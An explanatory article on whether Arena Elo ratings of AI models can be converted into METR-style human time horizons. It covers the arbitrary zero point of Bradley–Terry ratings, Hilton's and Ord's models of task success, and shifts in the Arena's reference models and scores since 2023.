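# Converting AI Elo ratings into human time horizons: the problem of the zero point

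## What an Elo rating and a time horizon measure

An Elo rating and a time horizon both measure how capable an artificial intelligence (AI) model is. To produce Elo ratings, people compare answers from two models and pick the one they prefer, and a formula turns many thousands of these picks into one number per model. A time horizon is based on tasks that people have been timed doing. It is the human completion time of tasks at which a model succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%.

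An Elo rating of 1,450 means nothing without the other ratings on the list, so people want to convert ratings into hours of human work, which are familiar to anyone who has held a job. Ideally, a single formula could be fitted once and reused. Whether such a formula can last depends on the zero point of each scale, meaning the convention or measurement that decides which ability gets which number. For a rating, the zero point depends on the rating pool (the set of competitors whose results against each other determine the ratings) and usually on a reference model, whose rating the list's operator chooses. For a time horizon, it depends on how many minutes particular people spent on particular tasks. Both zero points shift as models enter and leave the pool, operators choose other reference models, and evaluators hire other people and write other tasks.

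### Odds, log-odds and Elo points

The odds of winning are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A model that wins 64 contests in 100 has odds of 64 to 36, or about 1.8 to 1. The log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of the odds. It is zero for an even match, and the two opponents' log-odds are equal in size but opposite in sign. A gap in Elo points, named after Arpad Elo's chess rating system, is the log-odds multiplied by about 173.7, which makes a 400-point gap equal to odds of ten to one.

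| Rating gap | Odds for the stronger side | Log-odds | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 0.58 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 1.15 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 2.30 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 4.61 | 99% |

Elo points are based on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds that one competitor beats another equal the difference between their ratings. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) traces the model to Zermelo in 1929; Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Each competitor has a strength, π, whose logarithm is its rating, and competitor i beats competitor j with probability π_i / (π_i + π_j). Strengths of 3 and 1 give the stronger competitor a 75% win rate, as do strengths of 300 and 100. Multiplying every strength in a pool by the same number adds the same constant to every rating, so adding a constant to all the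 ratings doesn't change any predictions.

In the Elo model, odds also multiply along a chain of results. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. This is a fairly strong assumption, and real contests follow it only roughly, but it allows us to rank two models that have never been compared directly.

### From votes to an Arena score

The best-known ratings of AI models come from the Arena, a website that the research group LMSYS opened in spring 2023 as Chatbot Arena and that was later called LMArena. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), LMSYS's launch post, describes the procedure: a visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer before the site reveals the models' names. The first week brought about 4,700 votes on nine models, and Vicuna-13B, a small open model, came first with a rating of 1,169.

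At first LMSYS calculated ratings as chess federations do, game by game. After each vote, a model's rating moved in proportion to the difference between the predicted and the actual result, so recent games weighed more than old ones. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* update of December 2023 replaced this with a Bradley–Terry fit to all the votes at once. This suited the Arena because a model with fixed weights does not improve or decline as a chess player does, and LMSYS had the full record of games. The fit is a maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning that it finds the ratings under which the observed votes are most probable. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

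The result is the Arena score, a model's rating based on users' votes between paired answers. Under the policy that Arena (2026) published in April, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to be listed. New and leading models may appear in more battles than others, so the regression reweights the votes to cancel the effect. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the calculation assumes that the votes are an unbiased sample and that a chain of match-ups links every model to every other. If two groups of models had no battles between them, votes within each group could not determine how the groups compare.

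Finally, Arena multiplies the fitted coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000 so that the numbers look like chess ratings, a step it calls "purely cosmetic". (The 400 applies to base-ten logarithms; the equivalent for natural logarithms is 173.7.) The step is cosmetic for predicting votes, but the added 1,000 matters a good deal to anyone who wants to convert the ratings into hours.

An example in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published ranking code, gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a rating of 1,124 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash 1,061. The 63-point gap means users would prefer Pro in about 59 of 100 battles that have a winner. The 1,124 means very little on its own. Vicuna-13B, a small open model from 2023, has a rating of 1,169 in a different pool, but this doesn't make it better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models of 2025. Both ratings are correct within their own pools, but they can't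 be compared because the pools have unrelated zero points.

What people vote on also matters. When LMSYS sorted 50,000 prompts by topic, the topics ranged from role-playing and story writing to programming advice. A model wins in the Arena when a visitor prefers its answer, and nobody checks whether either answer was right.

### From timed people to a time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, instead built its measure starting from people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes a task suite, the set of tasks on which a time horizon is computed. It has 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, writing a program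 to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies with custom graphics-processor code takes eight hours. METR has since enlarged the suite to 228 tasks.

To give each task a length in human time, METR hires and times baseliners, skilled professionals who do not know the project beforehand. It discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's public data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and report that tasks usually had about four attempts each. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

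Then the models try. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times on every task; the current number is six, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page on which the organisation keeps its results. A program scores each run, and METR reduces the score to success or failure. For each model METR then fits a logistic curve, a smooth S-shape that falls from nearly 100% success on the shortest tasks towards zero on the longest, with the logarithm of human time along the bottom. In symbols:

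log-odds of success = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, β is the steepness of the model's curve, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the log-odds are zero, so the horizon is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

For example, the curve for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, crosses 50% at about 12 hours and 80% at about 70 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), which took the figures from METR's data file in October. Between 70 minutes and 12 hours, the log-odds of success fall from 1.39 to zero over about 3.4 doublings of task length, or about 0.41 per doubling. The same curve therefore predicts about 81% success on one-hour tasks and 40% on tasks of 24 working hours. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate is wide, running from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

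Multiplying that 0.41 by 173.7 gives about 72 Elo points per doubling. Although these points have the same unit as the Arena's, they measure success at finishing tasks rather than voters' preferences, so the two are not the same quantity.

The two formulas are similar, though, and both are related to item response theory, a family of models originally for school and psychological tests. These models estimate test-takers' abilities and questions' difficulties together from right and wrong answers, much as the Bradley–Terry model would if each opponent were a question. METR uses the same curve, but it sets a task's difficulty to the logarithm of the baseliners' time instead of estimating it from the models' results. As Kwa and colleagues point out, an ability score in ordinary item response theory may depend on how the other test-takers did, while METR can compute each model's horizon separately.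 Adding a new model therefore doesn't change the other models' time horizons, though it can change all their Arena scores.

METR corrects two common misreadings of time horizons on its results page. A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works; AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance on every 12-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR looked at its results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

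Opus 4.6 is no longer at the frontier. On November 20, 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models now complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

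### One formula, two constants

Far more models have ratings than horizons. The Arena compared more than 150 models in its first year, and hundreds now have ratings. METR published horizons for 33 models in the first edition of its suite and re-estimated only 14 of them for the larger one; Nguyen and Fithian had 26 horizons to work with. Evaluating one model involves about a thousand runs and usually takes at least one to two weeks, and baseliners had already spent 2,529 hours on the original tasks. METR does not promise to cover every notable release, and in the summer of 2026 its page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a horizon. METR also considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its suite of 228 tasks. Paired comparison has no such limit as long as voters still prefer one answer to the other.

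People already estimate horizons from other kinds of scores. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam criticises extrapolations of METR's series that use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks by item response theory. He argues that these extrapolations greatly overestimate how long a real research task a model can handle. Most of his criticism concerns the difference between tidy benchmark tasks and messy work, which would remain a problem even if a formula reproduced METR's numbers perfectly.

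Whoever uses a fixed conversion claims that one equation holds for every model, now and later:

log₂(horizon) = offset + rating / (points per doubling)

The slope of the conversion is set by the number of rating points per doubling of the horizon. With the horizon in hours, the offset determines which rating corresponds to one hour. In an invented example, a rating of 1,300 corresponds to one hour and each doubling takes 50 points. The offset is then −26, a model rated 1,400 has a horizon of four hours, and one rated 1,500 has a horizon of sixteen.

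If the operator gives the reference model 30 more points, every rating in the pool rises by 30, and the old formula overstates every horizon by about 50%, though no model has changed. This shift of the whole scale changes the formula's offset. A stretch of the scale changes the number of points per doubling. Suppose the gaps between models widen by a fifth around 1,300, perhaps because users have begun to ask questions on which the better model wins more often. The one-hour model keeps its rating and its horizon, but the old formula gives 5.3 hours for the four-hour model, now rated 1,420, and 28 hours for the sixteen-hour model, now rated 1,540. The formula needs 60 points per doubling instead of 50, and until it is corrected, its error grows with distance from the one-hour mark. Turnover in the rating pool can cause a shift, a stretch, or both.

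The zero of an Elo rating is a convention tied to a list of competitors that changes every month, so it lacks the fixed reference point that makes temperature conversion work. The zero of Celsius is also a convention, but it is tied to the freezing point of water, which stays the same. Adding 273.15 therefore always converts Celsius to kelvin, whose zero is a physical limit found by measurement.

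The conversion also depends on the people METR times. If they took twice as long on every task, every horizon would double, which would raise the offset in the example from −26 to −25 and leave the slope unchanged. If they were slower only on the long tasks, the slope would change.

A new task set can also change the slope of the conversion. When METR went from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. The gap between the two models grew from 4.0 doublings to 5.9. If their ratings differed by 300 points, the slope would have gone from about 75 points per doubling to about 51 without any new Arena votes. Some of that change is noise, since each model's confidence intervals overlap between the two editions, but a conversion fitted to the published estimates includes the noise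 in its slope.

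## What the mathematics of each scale fixes and what it leaves free

### Votes fix the gaps and leave the zero open

Adding the same number to every rating in a pool doesn't change any prediction. If ratings of 1,200, 1,100 and 1,000 fit ten million votes, ratings of 700, 600 and 500 fit them equally well.

The regression behind the Arena score does not fix a zero point. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, each vote becomes a row with one column per model, containing +1 for the model on the left of the screen, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others. The predicted log-odds that the left-hand model wins are its coefficient minus its opponent's, so adding the same number to every coefficient leaves every prediction unchanged. Maximum likelihood therefore has infinitely many equally good solutions, and whoever runs the regression needs an extra rule to choose one.

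*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* mentions three such rules. Bradley and Terry made all the strengths add up to one, the Arena's researchers fixed one model's score, and the framework itself sets the average score to zero. Given the same votes, all three rules produce the same win probabilities, but they change the existing models' scores by different amounts when a new model joins. Suppose two models have strengths of 3 and 1, and a newcomer arrives with a strength of 4. Under Bradley and Terry's rule, the old models go from 3/4 and 1/4 to 3/8 and 1/8, so each loses half its strength, or 120 Elo points. Under the zero-average rule, each loses about 48 points. If the weaker old model's score is the fixed one, neither loses any points.

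The 400 and the 1,000 in the Arena score are just as optional. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (Zhu, 2024) reproduces the Arena's code for the full fit, where both numbers are default arguments that a user can change.

Votes do fix the size of a point, however, once the 400 is agreed on. A 64% win rate then means a gap of 100 points, and a gap of 200 would predict the wrong win rate. This result depends on the plain Bradley–Terry model. The framework also fits a richer version, in which models differ in how much their performance varies and in how their performances vary together. Doubling every score and quadrupling every variance and covariance in that version leaves all predictions unchanged, so the votes no longer determine the size of a point. Anyone converting such scores into hours would have to supply the slope of the conversion as well as its offset.

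### Minutes supply the horizon's zero

METR's curve can be written with an intercept:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂ t

Here t is the human time in minutes and b is the steepness, called β in the earlier formula. Since log₂ 1 is zero, a is the model's log-odds on a one-minute task, and every doubling of the task's length takes away b. The log-odds reach zero when log₂ t = a/b, so the horizon is

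h = 2^(a/b)

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, a fit to METR's data gives a = 4.13 and b = 0.70. The fitted chance of success is 98% for one-minute tasks and falls to 50% after 5.9 doublings of task length, at about 60 minutes. If time is measured in hours, a falls to almost exactly zero and the horizon comes out as one hour. The intercept depends on the unit, but the horizon is the same length of time in either unit because the conversion between minutes and hours is fixed.

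The models' successes and failures alone cannot determine this number, because adding the same constant to both logarithms in b × (log₂ h − log₂ t) changes no prediction. Item response theory leaves the same freedom, and METR removes it by taking t from the baseliners' measured times. If the baseliners' clocks ran at half speed, every horizon would be half as long as it should be, and someone could find the mistake by timing more people. But no measurement could show whether Vicuna-13B's rating should be 1,169 or 169, because that choice is a convention.

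### Drift from updating game by game

An unchanged model's rating can move for two quite different reasons. One is the updating procedure. In the sequential Elo system that the Arena used at first, each battle changes the ratings by

new rating = old rating + K × (actual result − predicted result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant that sets the size of each rating change. Chess uses a K of 32 for novices and 16 for experienced players (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023, *Elo Uncovered*). If both sides have the same K, the winner gains as many points as the loser loses.

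Suppose ten equally good models have 1,400 points each. A newcomer that is really 200 points stronger also starts at 1,400. The formula predicts that it will win half its battles, but it wins 76%. With K at 16, it initially takes about 4 points per battle from its opponents on average, and the gap grows until it reaches 200 points. Since the eleven ratings must add up to 15,400, the newcomer settles near 1,582 and the ten old models near 1,382. Each old model has lost 18 points without getting any worse. A stream of strong newcomers starting at 1,400 would keep pushing the old models' ratings down, and weak ones would push them up.

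A simulation by Boubdir and colleagues illustrates the fixed total. Model A beat B 75% of the time, and B beat C 75% of the time. A single run gave ratings of about 1,539, 1,390 and 1,270 with K at 1, and 1,651, 1,381 and 1,168 with K at 16. Both sets add up to 4,200, three times the starting rating of 1,400, but A is 269 points above C in the first and 483 above it in the second. Given the two win rates, the gap should be 382. Shuffling the games into 100 different orders and averaging the results, with K at 16, gave a gap of 376.

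The sequential method makes ratings depend on the order of the comparisons and the step size, which have nothing to do with the models. Arena calls this method the online form and has replaced it with a batch form.

The batch form with a fixed reference model does not take points from old models in this way. At the maximum-likelihood solution, each model's total wins equal the number the ratings predict. Suppose the old ratings already satisfy this condition, and a strong newcomer then beats each old model exactly as often as its true rating implies. The new battles add equally to each old model's actual and predicted wins, so the old ratings still solve the equations. In practice, random variation in the votes shifts the old ratings slightly, but these shifts have no preferred direction and shrink as votes accumulate.

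### Drift when odds do not multiply

That argument assumes that a single rating for the new model predicts its results against every opponent. If this is false, a full refit can also change the old models' ratings, and collecting more votes won't prevent this.

Suppose that A beats B in 64% of battles, B beats C in 64%, and A beats C in 64%. Each of the first two results implies a gap of 100 points, so the Bradley–Terry model puts A 200 points above C and predicts that A beats C 76% of the time. The direct battles put the gap at 100. With C as the reference model, the ratings depend on which battles took place:

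| Battles in the record | A's rating above C | B's rating above C |
|---|---|---|
| A against B, and B against C | 200 | 100 |
| A against C, and B against C | 100 | 100 |
| All three pairs, equally often | 134 | 67 |

In the second row, A and B have equal ratings although A would beat B almost two times out of three. In the third row, none of the rating gaps matches the votes between its two models. Suppose A is the newcomer. Before it arrived, B stood 100 points above C. Once every pair has fought the same number of battles, B stands 67 above C. A's arrival has cut B's lead by 33 points, even though the reference model stayed fixed and the method was supposed to prevent such changes.

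An ordinary mix of questions could produce this example. If 72% of visitors' questions were so easy that voters chose between any two models at random, and the better model always won on the other 28%, the better model would win 64% of the time (half of 72%, plus 28%), whichever two models were playing. The three models still have a consistent order. In the terms of *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, the win rates satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. They fail linear stochastic transitivity, which requires every win rate to be the same strictly increasing function of the difference between the two models' scores. A leaderboard can therefore rank the models correctly but get the distances between them wrong, and a conversion into hours uses those distances.

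### Hilton's model: task length as a rating

In the forum post *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, Jacob Hilton treats a task as an opponent, which makes METR's curve a Bradley–Terry model.

His intuition is that a longer task has more steps, so its hardest step is likely to be harder. He gives each task T a whole number n_T and each model M a whole number n_M. To decide whether the model completes the task, draw n_T random numbers for the task and n_M for the model, all from the same distribution. The model succeeds if its largest number beats the task's largest. Every one of the n_M + n_T draws is equally likely to be the largest overall, so

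chance of success = n_M / (n_M + n_T)

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the model's and the task's numbers as the strengths. Hilton took the idea from a toy model in a paper on the board game Hex, where an agent with twice its opponent's computing power won about two thirds of the games.

He then assumes that n_T is proportional to the time the task takes a person. If a model has even odds on a one-hour task, it has odds of 1 to 2 on a two-hour task and 1 to 4 on a four-hour task. Each doubling of task time halves the odds, which lowers the log-odds by ln 2, or about 0.69. At 173.7 Elo points per unit of log-odds, that is about 120 points. This assumption fixes the slope, so Hilton's coefficient, which is the fitted steepness per doubling b divided by 0.69, should be about 1 for every AI model.

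Hilton tested the prediction by running METR's public code on METR's data. The table has five of the fourteen models, with horizons and points worked out from his fitted values:

| Model | a | b | Horizon, 2^(a/b) | Hilton's coefficient | Elo points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −2.29 | 0.49 | 2 seconds | 0.71 | 85 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | −0.56 | 0.78 | 36 seconds | 1.13 | 136 |
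| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.36 | 0.56 | 5 minutes | 0.81 | 97 |
| o1 | 2.70 | 0.51 | 39 minutes | 0.74 | 89 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.13 | 0.70 | 60 minutes | 1.01 | 122 |

The fourteen models' coefficients range from 0.71 for GPT-2 to 1.13 for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, or 85 to 136 points per doubling. The average is 0.86, or about 104 points. The human baseliners' curve was flatter, at 0.56. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives a matching average for the original suite, a steepness of roughly 0.6 per doubling in natural-log units, so the odds fall by a factor of about 1.8 each time the task length doubles.

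This is a decent result for a model with no adjustable slope, since the horizons in the table differ by a factor of more than a thousand and the coefficients by a factor of only 1.6. But twelve of the fourteen coefficients are below 1. Hilton attributes this to human time being a noisy measurement of a task's true n_T. Noise in the horizontal variable flattens the fitted line, so a true coefficient of 1 would come out somewhat lower.

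Newer models deviate further. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) refits the curves for ten strong models on METR's suite of 228 tasks. Converted to Hilton's coefficient, the point estimates range from 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 1.01 for Gemini 3 Pro, or 73 to 121 points per doubling. The three models with the longest horizons have the three flattest curves. The task set also matters. GPT-5's coefficient is 1.11 on the original suite and 0.79 on the larger one, so a doubling would correspond to 134 points on the original and 96 on the larger. Zhao gives no confidence intervals for these slopes, and some of the differences are surely noise.

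Outside METR's suite, the slopes differ more. METR found that success depends much more strongly on human time on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, than on Video-MME, where models answer questions about videos. When a benchmark's operators publish only an overall score, METR assumes a slope of 0.6 and calculates a horizon from the score. LiveCodeBench's true slope is much higher, so this assumption turned o4-mini's high overall score into a much longer horizon, though the model was only somewhat better than its predecessors. A rating conversion that uses a slope taken from other tasks could go wrong in the same way.

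Differences in slope also conflict with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a single rating, so the gap between two competitors has to be the same against every opponent. On the fitted curves in the table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet leads o1 by about 250 Elo points on one-minute tasks and by about 50 on one-hour tasks. The curves cross at about three hours, and on eight-hour tasks o1 leads by about 45 points. Which model should be rated higher therefore depends on the tasks they face, much as A's rating above C depended on whom A had played.

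### Ord's constant hazard rate

Hilton wrote his post as an alternative to a model by the philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, which treats a long task as a chain of steps. An agent must get through all of them, and it has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time. This is a constant hazard rate, as in radioactive decay, and it gives each agent a half-life equal to its 50% horizon:

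chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't simply repeat the process to do two days' work.

The two models agree at the horizon and differ increasingly on longer tasks:

| Task length relative to the horizon | Hilton: hardest step | Ord: constant hazard |
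|---|---|---|
| one quarter | 80% | 84% |
| one half | 67% | 71% |
| equal | 50% | 50% |
| double | 33% | 25% |
| four times | 20% | 6% |
| eight times | 11% | 0.4% |

Hilton's column falls by 120 Elo points with each doubling of task length. Ord's falls by 153 between half the horizon and the horizon, by 191 over the next doubling and by 280 over the one after that. If Ord's model were right, the number of points per doubling on an Elo scale built on tasks would depend on the length of the tasks in the suite.

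Ord argued that his curve fitted METR's results roughly as well as METR's own, with one free parameter instead of two. He judged the fit by eye and asked for a proper statistical comparison. He also compared the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR put at 15 minutes, with its 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The published ratio is 0.25, while Ord's model predicts 0.32 and Hilton's predicts exactly 0.25. This match should not count for much in Hilton's favour, because METR reads the 80% horizon off the same S-shaped curve that Hilton's model is meant to explain.

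The measured slopes are a better test. Under a single constant hazard rate, the slope would be at least 1 at every task length, but twelve of Hilton's fourteen slopes are below 1. Noise in the human times could account for part of the shortfall.

In a reply to the post, Ord said he was a huge fan of Bradley–Terry models. He pictures each competitor putting tickets into a hat, with one ticket drawn to decide the winner. The odds are then the ratio of the competitors' tickets. In his view, Elo spoils this by taking a base-ten logarithm, multiplying by 400 and adding about 1,200, which makes "three (!) arbitrary constants". Ord would have kept the scale multiplicative. A time horizon is already multiplicative in this sense, because doubling the horizon in Hilton's model doubles the tickets.

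Ord found it odd to set the agent's best draw against the task's hardest step. He thought it more natural for the agent to face a series of challenges of varying difficulty and have to pass each one. If all the steps are equally hard, this reduces to his own constant-hazard model, and if one step is far harder than the rest, it comes close to Hilton's hardest-step model. Hilton agrees that neither model is complete, since Ord's leaves out an agent's ability to recover from small errors and his own leaves out failures on easier steps. He recommends continuing to fit two-parameter curves for now, because the data are probably too noisy for anything more complex.

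Hamilton (2026) made the comparison that Ord had asked for, fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, a generalisation of Ord's in which the hazard rate can rise or fall as a task goes on. The hazard rate fell for every model. Hamilton also found that the Weibull and METR's logistic curve fitted about equally well, with the Weibull better for seven language models and the logistic better for seven. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, Ord withdrew his hypothesis of a constant rate. He noted that the two curves nearly coincide around the 50% horizon, but that the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the logistic's. Uncertainty about which curve is right therefore matters little for a conversion to 50% horizons but makes a conversion to 99% horizons unreliable.

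A falling hazard across a suite does not imply a falling hazard within any task. Suppose some tasks have a constant high risk of failure per minute and others a constant low risk. The success rate drops quickly at first, as the agent fails the risky tasks, and slowly afterwards, even though the risk within each task never changes. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao proves that any logistic horizon curve with a coefficient of 1 or less can come from such a mixture of constant hazards.

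Repeated runs of the same task give more information. If an agent that succeeds once at a task nearly always succeeds again, the tasks differ a lot from each other, and that difference can explain the flat curve. Zhao used METR's repeated runs in this way and found no model whose data show a hazard that declines within tasks. For the five strongest models on the original suite, the estimates suggest a rising hazard. These results depend on assumptions that the data can't verify, most importantly that a task of t minutes behaves like the first t minutes of a longer one.

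METR's curve is therefore compatible with Hilton's explanation, with a mixture of Ord's constant hazards, and with hazards that rise within each task. The Elo unit requires only that the log-odds of success be linear in the logarithm of human time, whatever produces the curve. METR's fit assumes this linearity, and Nguyen and Fithian relaxed the assumption in their re-analysis.

### How far a zero-point error carries

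If task length does work like a rating, the cost of a misplaced zero follows in a few lines. In Hilton's model, a model's horizon is the task length at which n_T equals n_M, and n_T is proportional to minutes. The horizon is therefore proportional to n_M. The model's Elo rating is 173.7 × ln n_M plus a constant, which is the same as 120 × log₂ h plus another constant. Solving for h gives

h = constant × 2^(rating/120)

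If the rating is d points too high, the converted horizon is too long by a factor of 2^(d/120). When Hilton's coefficient is c instead of 1, each doubling of the horizon takes 120 × c points, so the factor becomes 2^(d/(120 × c)).

| Zero-point error | c = 0.61 | c = 0.71 | c = 1 | c = 1.13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| 30 points | 1.33 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.17 |
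| 50 points | 1.61 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 1.29 |
| 100 points | 2.58 | 2.26 | 1.78 | 1.67 |
| 200 points | 6.64 | 5.09 | 3.17 | 2.78 |

The conversion is more sensitive to rating errors when the curve is flat, because each Elo point then corresponds to a larger share of a doubling. The 100-point disagreement about A and C in the three-model example would multiply A's converted horizon by 1.78 if c is 1, and by 2.58 at the slope of Claude Opus 4.6. The 18 points that each old model lost to the strong newcomer would shorten its horizon by only about 10% if c is 1.

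An error in the zero point multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor. An error of 100 points, for example, turns two minutes into three and a half and twelve hours into twenty-one. If the error is also constant over time, it doesn't affect the growth rate, so the doubling time is still right. Kwa and colleagues similarly trust the slope of METR's trend more than the horizon of any particular model, because a batch of unusually easy tasks would lengthen the horizons of all models together.

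A zero that keeps moving distorts the trend. If horizons really double every four months, ratings should rise by 360 points a year when c is 1. If the scale deflates by 30 points a year, ratings rise by only 330, and the formula gives a doubling time of about 4.4 months. With 120 points of deflation a year, it gives six months.

### Task points and Arena points

All of these points measure success at tasks, not voters' preferences, but the 120 would carry over to the Arena in one idealised case. Suppose users care only about whether an answer is correct, ask questions like METR's tasks, and vote only when exactly one of the two models has succeeded. Let X have a two-hour horizon and Y a one-hour horizon. In Hilton's model, an AI's odds of success on a task are its horizon divided by the task's length. If X and Y succeed or fail independently, the odds that X is the one that succeeded are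 the ratio of their separate odds, which is 2 to 1 for a task of any length. X would therefore stand 120 points above Y.

The result no longer holds if ties are split, as the Arena does. On one-hour tasks, X succeeds two thirds of the time and Y half the time. With ties split, X scores 58%, a gap of 58 Elo points. On one-minute tasks both models nearly always succeed, so X scores 50.4% and the gap is 3 points. The same doubling of the horizon can therefore produce a gap of 120, 58 or 3 points, depending on how the operator treats ties and what users ask. Real users also reward length and layout.

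The 120-point rule therefore gives a rough idea of how much error a shifted zero can cause. An Arena conversion needs its own number of points per doubling instead of 120, estimated from models that have both an Arena score and a time horizon. The error rule then uses that number.

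## How the Arena's scores have shifted since 2023

A conversion between Arena scores and hours depends on the date of the leaderboard that supplies the scores. Arena has released a dataset of every leaderboard it has published since May 2023, and in it the mean score of the top five text models rises from a little over 1,000 to nearly 1,500. A 500-point gap means odds of about 18 to 1 in favor of the higher-rated model, and most of the rise surely comes from better models. But the operators have also changed the rating method, the reference model, the treatment of style and the rules for collecting and discarding votes. Each of these changes can move the score of a model that hasn't itself changed.

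### Two reference models

In a copy of the Arena's early ranking code on Hugging Face, the sequential version starts every model at 1,000 points, sets K to 4, and has no reference model. LMSYS reshuffled the votes 1,000 times and combined the results to reduce the effect of vote order. When it switched to the Bradley–Terry fit in December 2023, it found that the two methods gave very similar average ratings and almost the same ranking, so the change of formula alone probably moved few scores by much. The main gain was narrower confidence intervals.

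The Bradley–Terry version in the same file does have a reference model. After fitting, it shifts all the scores by the same amount so that LLaMA-13B, an early open model from Meta, gets exactly 800.

By 2025 the reference model had changed. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which analyses votes from April to July of that year, Mixtral-8x7B is set to 1,114 every time the leaderboard is calculated. LMArena doesn't explain why it uses that number. Since it isn't round, the operators may have given Mixtral the score it already had, in which case the switch caused no jump in scores. An undated copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face, from about March 2025 judging by the newest models on it, fits this guess. Its lowest score is exactly 800, as expected if LLaMA-13B kept the score the old rule gave it.

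Arena has not announced another reference since Mixtral at 1,114, and it has not publicly committed to keeping that one. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), which covers method changes from July 2025 to October 2026, has no entry about the reference model. The current policy, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, doesn't mention a reference model.

Leaving out the reference model has a large effect on scores. The preview version of Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, scores 1,404 in the copy from about March 2025. The same version scores 1,071 in the example that LMArena published with its Arena-Rank code, which sets no reference model. Different votes account for some of the 333-point difference, but most of it comes from the zero point. At 120 points per doubling, a 333-point difference would change a converted horizon by a factor of nearly seven.

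LMArena wrote that fixing Mixtral's score makes scores comparable across time periods. This is only true if voters' opinion of Mixtral relative to the other models stays the same. If users began to ask harder questions, on which Mixtral lost more often to every other model, the gap between Mixtral and the others might widen by 20 points. Because Mixtral's score is fixed, every other score would rise by 20. The leaderboard would show hundreds of models improving at once, although none of them had changed.

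### Unchanged models at four dates

Four published leaderboards allow a comparison of the same models over about 18 months. The September 2023 scores come from a copy of the table in Hugging Face (2023), and the December scores come from LMSYS's post. The scores for March 29, 2024 come from *Diference in Elo between HF Leaderboard and Colab Notebook*, a forum thread in which eduagarcia asked why the published numbers differed slightly from those the public code produced. The last column comes from a copy of the leaderboard from about March 2025.

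| Model | Sept 2023 | Dec 2023 | March 2024 | About March 2025 | Known cause of movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 1,193 (both versions together) | 1,201 | – | – | LMSYS separated the versions and changed the method |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 1,193 (both versions together) | 1,153 | – | – | Same |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 version | 1,118 (versions together) | 1,112 | – | – | Same |
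| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 version | – | 1,217 | 1,252 | 1,250 | None published |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | – | 1,255 | 1,247 | None published |

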